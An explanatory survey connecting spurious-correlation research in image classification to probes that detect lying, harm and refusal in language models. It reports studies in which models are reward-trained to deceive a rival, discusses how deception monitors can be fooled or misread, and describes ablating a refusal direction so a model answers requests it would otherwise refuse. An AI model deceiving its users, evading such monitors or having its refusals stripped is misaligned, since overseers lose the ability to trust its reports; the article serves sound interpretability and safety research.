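# Spurious-correlation research and the extraction of honesty, harm and refusal features from language models

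## Shortcuts in training data and directions in activation space

In machine learning, a correlation between the label a classifier should predict and some other property of the data is spurious if it holds in the training examples but may not hold elsewhere. A classifier can then score well by detecting the other property. Research on this problem, mostly on images, has produced training methods that reduce the classifier's reliance on the correlation, and proofs that no method can do so under some conditions. People who study the internals of large language models face a similar problem. They search the numbers a model computes for a signal that marks a lie, a harmful request or a coming refusal, which they hope to use to monitor the model or change its behavior. They find the signal using labelled examples, so if most of the lies in those examples share a tone or follow an instruction,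 the signal may track the tone or the instruction-following instead of the lying.

### Shortcut learning

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the usual illustration of a shortcut, a cow on a beach. A commercial image tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The paper also reports tests that measured this effect with camera traps, which are wildlife cameras fixed in one spot, so the background hardly changes between pictures. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine other locations in the same region.

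*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures under the name "shortcut learning", where a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under changed conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small network sorts images of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners and are smaller. Sorting by shape, by number of white pixels or by position therefore classifies every training image correctly, and the network learned to sort by position. A test set split off at random from the same images cannot reveal this, because all three rules classify it correctly too. Detecting it requires images on which the rules give different answers. Nothing in the training images makes shape the correct rule, although it is the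 one people want the network to use.

Here, shape is the *intended feature* (also called the core or invariant feature), the property the classifier is meant to detect. Position is a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with the label in training but need not do so elsewhere. The problem persists in models newer than the 2018 networks. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared how well current vision models recognize an object among its usual neighbours and among unusual ones, such as a cow beside a clock. Across five model families, scores were 5 to 11 percentage points lower when the neighbours were unusual. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it.

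### Groups, averages and the worst case

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the effect in a controlled setting. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

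All examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature form a *group*; Waterbirds has four. A simplified version with round numbers shows why groups matter:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | 475 | 25 |
| **Landbird** | 25 | 475 |

A rule that labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird is right on 950 of 1,000 images, or 95%. But it is wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, so its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst, is 0%. A rule that looks only at the bird and is wrong one time in ten, whatever the background, has a worst-group accuracy of 90%. Its average accuracy is also 90%, which is lower than the background rule's.

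Ordinary training uses *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which picks the classifier f that minimizes the mean loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the prediction for input xᵢ is from its label yᵢ. This formula has no term for the spurious feature. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that ERM therefore favours the spurious feature when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the intended feature. The obvious alternative is to minimize the mean loss of the group where it is highest, but this requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

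When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but 60.0% on the worst group. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so this gap did not show in its training accuracy.

The background rule's accuracy depends on the proportions in the table. With 250 images in each cell, the data is *group-balanced*, and the background rule drops to 50% while the bird rule stays at 90%. With 500 images in each of the two large cells and none in the others, which is called *complete correlation*, the background rule classifies 100% of the training images correctly.

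An *environment* is a part of the data collected under its own conditions, such as the pictures from one camera trap. Groups are defined by what the examples contain, so a single environment can include all four groups in its own proportions. Suppose 95% of birds match their background in one national park and 80% in another. The background then predicts the type of bird less well in the second park, while the bird's shape predicts it equally well in both. Some methods use that difference to tell the two features apart without group labels. Differences between environments can also create shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on its X-ray scans, and could predict a fair share of cases from that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

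### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. The list for a given token at a given layer is a vector x, called an *activation*, which usually has thousands of entries. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in activation space, so that the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation lies along that direction.

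A *probe* is a small classifier that takes x as its input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes for image networks and compared them to thermometers because they measure each layer without affecting the network. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe computes w·x + b, with the weights w and constant b learned in training, and converts the result into a probability. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can recover the label from that layer, but not that the model uses this information. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the use of probes on language models to Azaria and Mitchell, who in 2023 trained classifiers on hidden activations to predict whether a statement is true.

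The simplest way to get a direction, which requires no training, is to subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, favour this *difference of means* over logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe. If a model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from the unrelated feature, while the difference of means still points along truth. The argument assumes that the unrelated feature varies independently of truth.

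Spurious correlation breaks that assumption. Suppose each activation is y·u + a·v, where y is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, a is +1 if the answer follows an instruction and −1 if it breaks it, and u and v are the directions for the two properties. True answers take the place of waterbirds and instruction-following takes the place of water, with the same counts as before. Among the 500 true answers, a averages (475 − 25)/500 = 0.9, and among the 500 false ones it averages −0.9. The difference of means is therefore 2u + 1.8v. If u and v are equally long, nearly half of a vector labeled "truth" is instruction-following. Group-balanced data would give 2u, while complete correlation would give 2u + 2v, and the data would provide no way to separate the two parts.

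Logistic regression can do better on the same 1,000 answers because the 50 exceptions increase the loss of any boundary that depends on v. In an example this free of noise, they are enough to remove that dependence. But if u and v are not at right angles, the direction unaffected by v is no longer u, so the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for changing it.

Two simple operations can change a concept, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to refusal. Let r be the direction, scaled to length one. *Adding* the direction replaces x with x + αr, where the positive number α sets the strength, and should cause refusals. *Ablating* it replaces x with x − (x·r)r, which removes the part of x along r and should prevent refusals. With x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4). If r is a mixture, both operations act on the mixture.

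Detectors are usually scored by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect inversion. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that reversing a score with an AUROC of *a* gives one with an AUROC of 1 − *a*, so the information is still present when the AUROC is near 0. A high AUROC, like a high average, can hide a shortcut. In the table of birds, a detector that responds only to the background has an AUROC of 0.95 over all 1,000 images and 0 over the 50 exceptions.

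### What a clean feature would have to do

A feature for honesty, harm or refusal is called *clean* here if it tracks the concept even when the concept's usual correlates are absent, does not respond to those correlates alone, and can be intervened on without changing anything but the concept. A clean honesty probe flags a lie that the user told the model to tell, and does not flag a true answer in the wrong format. A clean harm feature responds to a polite request for a poison recipe but not to a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Ablating a clean refusal direction makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, without changing its arithmetic or its recognition of harmful requests.

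For reading a concept, this means high accuracy in the two small cells of the table. For intervening on one, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a score. The test takes a feature that supposedly encodes a city's continent, runs the model on a sentence about Paris, and overwrites the feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer Asia when asked for the continent of Paris, but still answer French when asked what people in Paris speak. The "Cause" score is the share of successes on the first kind of question, the "Iso" score is the share on the second, and the final score is their average. An intervention that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would score 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso, for a final score of 0.5. An intervention that did nothing would also get 0.5, with 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso. Huang and colleagues caution that a model may not represent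 two attributes separably at all. In that case, an intervention can isolate an attribute only to a degree, and the limit may lie in the model rather than the method.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four requirements for a belief-like representation: it should be accurate, stay coherent across negations and rephrasings, work the same way across subject areas, and be used by the model in producing its output. The last requirement matters because a probe can cleanly pick out a property that has no influence on what the model writes. Accuracy and coherence do little to distinguish truth from properties that usually accompany it. For example, "believed by most Westerners" is nearly as accurate and coherent as "true" on any list of settled facts.

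### From birds to true answers

With these terms the two fields line up as follows.

| | Waterbirds | An honesty probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended feature** | Kind of bird | Whether the answer is true |
| **Spurious feature** | Background | Whether the answer follows the instruction |
| **Rare groups** | Waterbirds on land, landbirds on water | True answers that break the instruction, false answers that follow it |
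| **What training adjusts** | The image network | The probe alone |
| **Where the label comes from** | The species in the photograph | A stand-in for what the model believes |

The rare groups are easy to construct. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ask a model for 7 + 6 and tell it to put the answer in square brackets. They then supply either the correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one, 11, in square brackets. A complete correlation can be constructed too. In a game that Jayabahu designed, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. In the ally's rounds, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those rounds is like a bird classifier trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

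The differences in the last two rows of the table affect which methods carry over. An image classifier usually learns its features and its decision rule together, so a method can try to change either. A probe is trained on a frozen language model, so it can only weight the features that earlier training produced. Methods that change a network's features therefore have no direct use in probing, though they may be useful in fine-tuning, which updates the language model itself. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) presents the closest method in image research. It freezes a trained network and refits only the last layer by logistic regression on group-balanced data, which is mathematically the same as training a linear probe.

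Honesty labels are also harder to check than image labels. Anyone who knows birds can check whether a photograph shows a gull, but a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and nobody observes what a language model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein note that economists elicit beliefs by paying people for accurate forecasts, which fails with a system that cannot receive the money. Researchers instead use statements so well settled that the model surely has them right, but the truth of such statements coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. Von Klinski and colleagues use the model's "default belief", which they define as the stance it takes consistently over five sampled answers as an ordinary assistant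 with no incentive to lie. They discard every question on which that stance is factually wrong. This makes the labels dependable, but it also means that default belief and truth agree completely in their data, so no example shows a model sincerely mistaken. Refusal avoids this problem because it is visible in the output. Harm falls in between, since people can read the request but may disagree about how dangerous it is.

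## When the training data cannot tell two features apart

Some training sets do not determine which of two features is the intended one, and collecting more data of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved this for data that come from several environments but are not labeled by environment.

### One dataset, two explanations

The example that Lin and colleagues use has a label and two features, each of which is either 0 or 1. It helps to picture the features as the shape of a handwritten digit and its colour. Half of the labels are 0 and half are 1, and the features match the label with these probabilities:

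| | Colour matches | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape matches** | 0.6375 | 0.1125 |
| **Shape does not match** | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

Shape matches the label in 75% of examples and colour in 85%. The two features disagree in 32.5% of examples, so they are far from perfectly correlated.

One process that yields this table starts from the shape. The label is chosen to match the shape with probability 0.75 in every environment. The colour is then chosen to match the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in another of equal size, for an average of 0.85. Both features match the label with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, and the other cells can be calculated the same way.

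In a different process, the label copies the colour with probability 0.85 in both environments. The shape then copies the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, which averages 0.75. The product is again 0.6375, and the other cells match too. But the intended feature, the one whose relation to the label stays fixed, is now the colour.

| | Shape matches in the two environments | Colour matches in the two environments |
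|---|---|---|
| **Shape is intended** | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.80 and 0.90 |
| **Colour is intended** | 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.85 and 0.85 |

Someone who knows which environment each example came from can see which rate is constant. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses this information to look for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment. Pooling leaves only the averages, 0.75 and 0.85, which are the same in both rows. A model trained on the pooled data must use shape, colour or both, and whichever it uses will be wrong for at least one of the two processes.

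The general theorem assumes a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. It counts the direct causes of the label Y as the intended features, Xᵥ, and calls the spurious ones Xₛ. Lin and colleagues prove that a different set of intended features, one that includes at least part of Xₛ, can generate exactly the same joint distribution of inputs and labels. With one feature of each sort the proof is short. Draw Xₛ first, then draw Y from its distribution given Xₛ, then draw Xᵥ given both. By the chain rule of probability,

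P(Xₛ) · P(Y | Xₛ) · P(Xᵥ | Y, Xₛ) = P(Xᵥ, Xₛ, Y),

so the data look the same although the formerly spurious feature now causes the label. With several intended features, the proof swaps out only one of them. It therefore guarantees that some wrong set of features fits the data, not that every wrong set does. A larger sample cannot help, because the theorem concerns the distribution itself.

Lin and colleagues then trained classifiers on two image datasets built to match the two processes. In CMNIST the intended feature is the digit's shape, and in MCOLOR it is the colour. In the test images the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. Test accuracy was as follows:

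| Method | Uses environment labels | CMNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| **EIIL** | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| **IRM** | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) is designed to work without environment labels. It trains an ordinary classifier, uses it to infer environments, and then looks for features that are stable across them. This works if the ordinary classifier relies on the spurious feature. Colour is the better predictor in both CMNIST and MCOLOR, so ordinary training favours colour and EIIL discards it. Discarding colour is correct for CMNIST but wrong for MCOLOR. EIIL would seem to have solved the problem if it were tested only on CMNIST, where it does as well as IRM without being given the environments.

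### Information that settles the question

Knowing the environments is enough in the example, but often nobody has recorded them. The method that Lin and colleagues propose, also called ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable Z instead, such as the time or place at which someone took each picture. It learns a function ρ that sorts examples into environments using Z alone, and trains against the objective

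R(ω) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(ω) − Rₖ(ωₖ)].

Here R is the average loss of the shared classifier ω, Rₖ is the loss within environment k, and ωₖ is the classifier that does best in that environment. The bracket is zero if ω is already the best classifier for environment k. Training searches for a split that makes the penalty large and for features that keep the penalty small under that split.

Whether this finds the intended features depends on two conditions on Z. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once X is known.

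- Once the intended features are known, no split may add information about the label: H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ).
- For every spurious feature, some split must add information: H(Y | Xₛ) − H(Y | Xₛ, ρ(Z)) must exceed some positive constant.

In the process that starts from shape, the environment label meets both conditions. It leaves the uncertainty given shape at 0.811 bits and lowers the uncertainty given colour from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. This small reduction is the only difference between the two explanations. Lin and colleagues prove that the conditions are sufficient, under some further assumptions about the features and the classifier, and that the method fails if either condition is violated. The guarantee covers the selection of given features and linear mixtures of them, but not features that a deep network learns.

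A corollary shows that Z cannot be built from the inputs and labels already in the dataset, which is why EIIL is unreliable. In an extreme case, all examples labelled 0 go in one environment and all those labelled 1 go in the other. The environment then reveals the label, and even the intended feature looks unstable. EIIL violates the same condition because it assigns each example a weight based on its input and label.

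How much Z helps depends on what it contains. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, models had to detect smiles in data where smiling correlated with gender. ERM reached 47.6% in the worst test environment. ZIN did the same when Z was one other annotation of the photographs, but it reached 67.3% when Z was seven, including age and eyeglasses. IRM, which was given the gender labels, reached 75.0%. In classifying land cover from satellite data, ZIN reached 66.1% on a new continent with location as Z and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues say climate did worse because its variables carry information about the land cover itself, which breaks the first condition.

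Assumptions can take the place of Z. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) studies data such as molecules, in which an intended and a spurious substructure both predict the label. Mixing two environments can make the two substructures predict it equally well, and then no method can separate them. The paper rules this out by assuming that the relation between the two correlation strengths is the same across environments. Environment labels are not always enough either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the environments do not differ in the spurious feature, the intended one can stay unidentifiable even with unlimited data. It also shows, under a hardness assumption, that finding an identifiable feature can still take an infeasible amount of computation.

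### A truth probe trained on truthful answers

Truth probes can face a more extreme case, in which two features are completely correlated in the training data. Jayabahu built the ally-and-rival game to study this case. In one round, the system prompt states that an access flag is 1, and an ally asks for the flag's value and supplies a code in which L means 0 and K means 1. The model should give an ally the true answer, K, but give a rival the false answer, L. The letters change from round to round, so no letter always stands for the same answer.

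Call the secret bit t and the answer that the game prescribes a. In the ally's rounds a = t, and in the rival's rounds a = 1 − t. Suppose a researcher trains one probe to predict t and another to predict a, both on the ally's rounds. The activations and the labels are the same in both cases, so the result is the same probe twice. In the rival's rounds the two labels are opposites, and any pair of rounds that the probe ranks correctly for t it ranks wrongly for a. It follows that

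AUROC for t + AUROC for a = 1.

Jayabahu confirmed this at 751 combinations of model configuration and layer, but the identity follows from the labels alone, so the check tests only the code. A "truth probe" with an AUROC of 0.1 on deceptive answers is therefore also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.9. A probe for the prescribed answer would produce the same low score, which people may instead take as a sign that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

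The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. Jayabahu trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding truthful answers to the ally and false answers to the rival, until it answered the rival falsely in every test round. At the model's final layer, the probe trained on the ally's rounds averaged an AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs for the true bit in the rival's rounds. A probe trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs. On four other reward-trained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the first probe scored between 0.000 and 0.056, and the second scored 1.000.

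On four of the reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was between 0.53 and 0.59. Reversing the sign of a probe would give −1, so the better probe is not a reversed copy of the worse one. A linear probe also could not have computed the true bit from the prescribed answer and the asker's role alone, because the bit equals the prescribed answer for one role and its opposite for the other.

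A probe trained on the ally's rounds is not always inverted. Two models learned to give the rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In several of the models whose final layer gave inverted scores, the ally-trained probe ranked the true bit perfectly at earlier layers. So the labels alone do not determine whether the probe is inverted.

It is unclear how much of the jump from 0.006 to 1.000 comes from separating the two labels. The mixed training set was also about twice as large (700 rounds against roughly 350), and Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers. The mixed set included rival rounds labelled with the truth, which may not be available to someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying.

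A larger limitation is that the prompt states the bit. The mixed probe could read it by layer 4, so it may be reading a copy of the input rather than something the model computed. In a variant, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues under a stated rule. A mixed probe on a Gemma model instructed to deceive then stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which counts against simple copying. But no model in this variant deceived the rival reliably, and three attempts to train one with reinforcement learning failed, so the contrast between near 0 and 1.000 has not been reproduced for inferred facts.

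A perfect probe also does not show that the model uses the bit. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

Many deception probes have a milder form of this problem. Researchers often tell a model to be honest in half of the examples and to deceive in the other half, then train the probe to tell the two instructions apart. If the model lies at rate dₕ under the honest instruction and at rate d_d under the deceptive one, the label "told to deceive" agrees with "lied" in a share

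γ = ½ [(1 − dₕ) + d_d]

of the examples in which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. A Llama model with rates of 0.118 and 0.688 gives γ = 0.785. A Gemma model and a Qwen model obeyed perfectly, which gives γ = 1, and no example then separates lying from having been told to lie. The more obedient the model, the fewer useful exceptions it supplies. To obtain 25 of them, Jayabahu calculates, takes about 500 trials at γ = 0.95 and 2,500 at γ = 0.99.

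### Refitting the probe for each condition

The same ambiguity can produce differences between conditions even when no information has been lost. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen different system prompts about how to treat the rival, leaving its weights unchanged, and used one prompt as the reference. A probe trained once, on the reference prompt, scored AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on all fourteen others. Probes trained afresh on each prompt's ally rounds had AUROCs in the rival's rounds from 0.080 to 1.000, but given the reference probe's results, the low scores don't show that certain wordings make the model hide the truth.

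The gap was widest on one prompt, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both probes had correctly classified every held-out ally round under that prompt, so the usual held-out check could not have revealed the difference. The model's rate of deception did not explain it either, because the model deceived the rival at almost the same rate under two prompts, 0.803 and 0.805, while the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080 respectively.

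A frozen probe can also mislead. One probe's score fell to 0.282 when it was moved from a task where the prompt stated the bit to one where a reward-trained Gemma model had to infer it, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted scores before treating a difference as a change in what the model represents.

### Human simulators and arbitrary features

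Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raised this concern before these experiments, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and another part, the reporter, learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers for scenes they can fully understand. The reporter is meant to become a "direct translator", which turns what the prediction model has worked out into an answer. It could instead become a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give identical answers on the training scenes, so they have identical loss. Their answers differ when a thief fakes what the camera shows in a way that no person would notice.

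In spurious-correlation terms, the intended feature is what the prediction model has inferred, and the spurious feature is what a person would believe. Any mistake in the human labels makes the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces it and so fits the labels better.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding training scenes on which the two reporters differ. A trusted person could tamper with the camera, fool other people and then label the scene correctly. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that checks for every trick a person could think of. If people use AI assistants to understand more of the world, a reporter that simulates the assisted people also fits their labels. They conclude that, in the worst case, data alone is not enough and training also needs some pressure towards the direct translator. The argument does not establish that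 real networks learn human simulators, but it does identify a limit on the remedy used in the ally-and-rival game. Jayabahu could label the deceptive rounds in that game because the experiment set the bit, whereas nobody can label the vault scenes that would distinguish the two reporters.

One response is to do without human labels and use the logic of truth instead. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on the ground that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. The method turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). After removing the average difference between texts that end in "Yes" and those that end in "No", it trains a probe p to minimize

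[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term asks for the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this objective perfectly, so consistency under negation is not enough to identify truth. For example, let h(q) be 1 if question q has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The first term becomes [h − h]² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A further theorem shows that, under a symmetrized version of the objective, for any probe and any way of classifying the questions, there is another probe with the same loss that classifies them that way.

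Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. In their experiments, training sometimes did. They asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla about the sentiment of film reviews and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods had found the sentiment without the extra word, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance when it was added. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

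In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character named Alice's opinion on whether the review was positive or negative, and the unsupervised probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues expect that more consistency requirements will not solve the problem, because a capable model can represent other people's beliefs, which are also consistent.

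### Features that never varied in training

To pick up "Banana" under the CCS objective, a linear probe must give a high output for "Banana" with one ending of the pair and a low output for "Banana" with the other. It must therefore respond to the *exclusive or* (XOR) of the word and the ending, which is true if exactly one of two conditions holds. A linear probe cannot read the XOR of two features from their directions alone, so such combinations might be unavailable to it.

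Linear probes can often read combinations of features from a model, including the exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. In LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, probes can tell with almost perfect accuracy whether a statement begins with "Alice:" or contains "not", but not both. The model has no apparent use for this combination. If its weights are shuffled, probes can still read the two simple features but not their XOR, so the XOR seems to result from what the model learned in training and not merely from its large number of dimensions. Researchers have not settled why trained models represent such combinations. They may be by-products of other computations, or the model may compute many combinations in case a later layer needs them.

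A feature a and the combination "a XOR b" have the same value whenever b is false. If b is false throughout the training data, the two are completely correlated, and nobody would have thought to balance b because it never varied. Suppose a is truth and b is "the statement is about medicine". Truth and "truth XOR medicine" fit a training set without medical statements equally well, but they give opposite answers on medical statements. The ally-and-rival game has the same structure. The true bit is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the asker's role, and training on the ally's rounds alone holds the role constant.

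This could ruin almost every probe, since any training set holds countless properties fixed, but whether it does depends on the relative lengths of two vectors. Let u be the vector for a and w the vector for "a XOR b", at right angles to each other. The difference of means on training data where b is false is 2u + 2w. Where b is true, the part along w has the wrong sign, so the score separates the two classes by an amount proportional to |u|² − |w|². The probe still ranks every example correctly if u is longer than w, but it is no better than chance if they are equally long.

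In practice, many probes carry over to new data, which suggests that the simple features usually have the longer vectors. In LLaMA-2-13B, for example, "Alice:" and "not" lie along two of the three directions in which activations vary most, while their XOR appears only from about the sixth. A truth probe trained on statements that begin with "Alice:" also works on statements that begin with "Bob:". Probes transfer much less reliably from plain statements to negated ones.

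### What carries over to probes

The theorem of Lin and colleagues concerns what a set of inputs and labels can determine, regardless of the model trained on them. It therefore applies to activations as well as images, and to deeper probes as well as linear ones. Pretraining may have made truth more prominent in the activations than competing features, in which case a probe may well find it. But this is an additional assumption that the same probe data cannot confirm, and Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly.

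Researchers who train probes often know how the labels were produced, which the theorem leaves out. If they label factual statements by truth and include true answers that break an instruction and false answers that follow it, instruction-following no longer fits the labels. Many other features still agree with truth on every example, but new examples can rule some of them out.

The same ambiguity as in the digits example arises when the label is only a stand-in for the feature of interest. Suppose people judge from transcripts whether a model believed its own answer, and their judgments match the model's belief in 75% of cases and the answer's plausibility in 85%. Belief and plausibility often disagree, but we cannot tell from the judgments alone which of the two has a stable relation to them.

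Even labels that separate two features may not yield the right direction. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected answers to mathematics and film questions from four models of up to 14 billion parameters, then asked each model whether it believed its own answer was correct. Correctness and self-judgement conflict when the model endorses a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. If u is the direction for correctness and v the one for self-judgement, the difference of means over the cases without conflict is 2u + 2v. By the same calculation as for the XOR features, this direction ranks endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones if v is longer than u. Lu found this ranking in most layers after the early ones.

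Lu then computed the difference of means between all correct and incorrect answers, including the conflict cases. When tested on the other subject, this direction still followed self-judgement in all eight comparisons. Giving the four groups equal weight should remove self-judgement from the correctness direction, but the new direction also tended to rank the conflict cases the wrong way round on the other subject. The correctness direction therefore failed to transfer even though the data distinguished the two features. Lu used only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only answers that it judged with high confidence, so the result does not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

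The theorem does not imply that the intended feature is missing from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues report that in the "Banana" experiment, logistic regression trained with sentiment labels worked well where the unsupervised methods had failed. The reward-trained Gemma model's activations likewise contained the true bit even though the ally-trained probe scored 0.006. In both cases, labelled examples on which the candidate features disagreed were enough to recover the intended one. When a probe fails on the rare groups, that is a reason to look for such examples before concluding that the model lacks the feature.

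## Training across several environments

In the digits example, invariant risk minimization (IRM) could separate shape from colour because it had environment labels, and two environments were enough. A probe on a language model may face thousands of spurious features instead of one, so whether IRM can help there depends on how many environments it needs.

### One classifier for every environment

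Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduce the method with a regression problem. A number Y has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂. In environment e,

X₁ = noise with variance e²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance e²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

Regressing Y on its cause gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Regressing Y on its effect gives the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂, which is 2e²/(2e² + 1), or e²/(e² + ½). That coefficient changes with e:

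| | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient on the cause alone** | 1 | 1 |
| **Coefficient on the effect alone** | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| **Coefficients on cause and effect together** | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| **Mean squared error, cause alone** | 1 | 4 |
| **Mean squared error, effect alone** | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| **Mean squared error, both** | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The cause is the only stable predictor but also the least accurate one, so ordinary training (ERM) on the pooled data gives the effect, X₂, a large weight. Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor that also works in unseen environments, such as one in which X₂ is always 1,000,000. There, a predictor with a weight of 0.8 on X₂ would be off by about 800,000, while the regression on the cause would be as accurate as before.

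Two simpler remedies fail on this example. Minimizing the error in the worst training environment amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the training errors, which still rewards using X₂. Requiring a feature to have the same distribution in every environment would discard X₁, because the spread of X₁ also depends on e.

IRM instead asks for a stable relation between the feature and the label. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w on top of it. With Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

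minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimizes Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

A representation that keeps only X₁ meets the constraint because the best coefficient is 1 in every environment, while one that keeps only X₂ violates it because the best coefficient is 0.67 in one environment and 0.89 in the other. A representation that discards everything also meets the constraint, which is why the objective still includes the loss.

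Checking the constraint exactly means solving a separate optimization problem in each environment for every candidate Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

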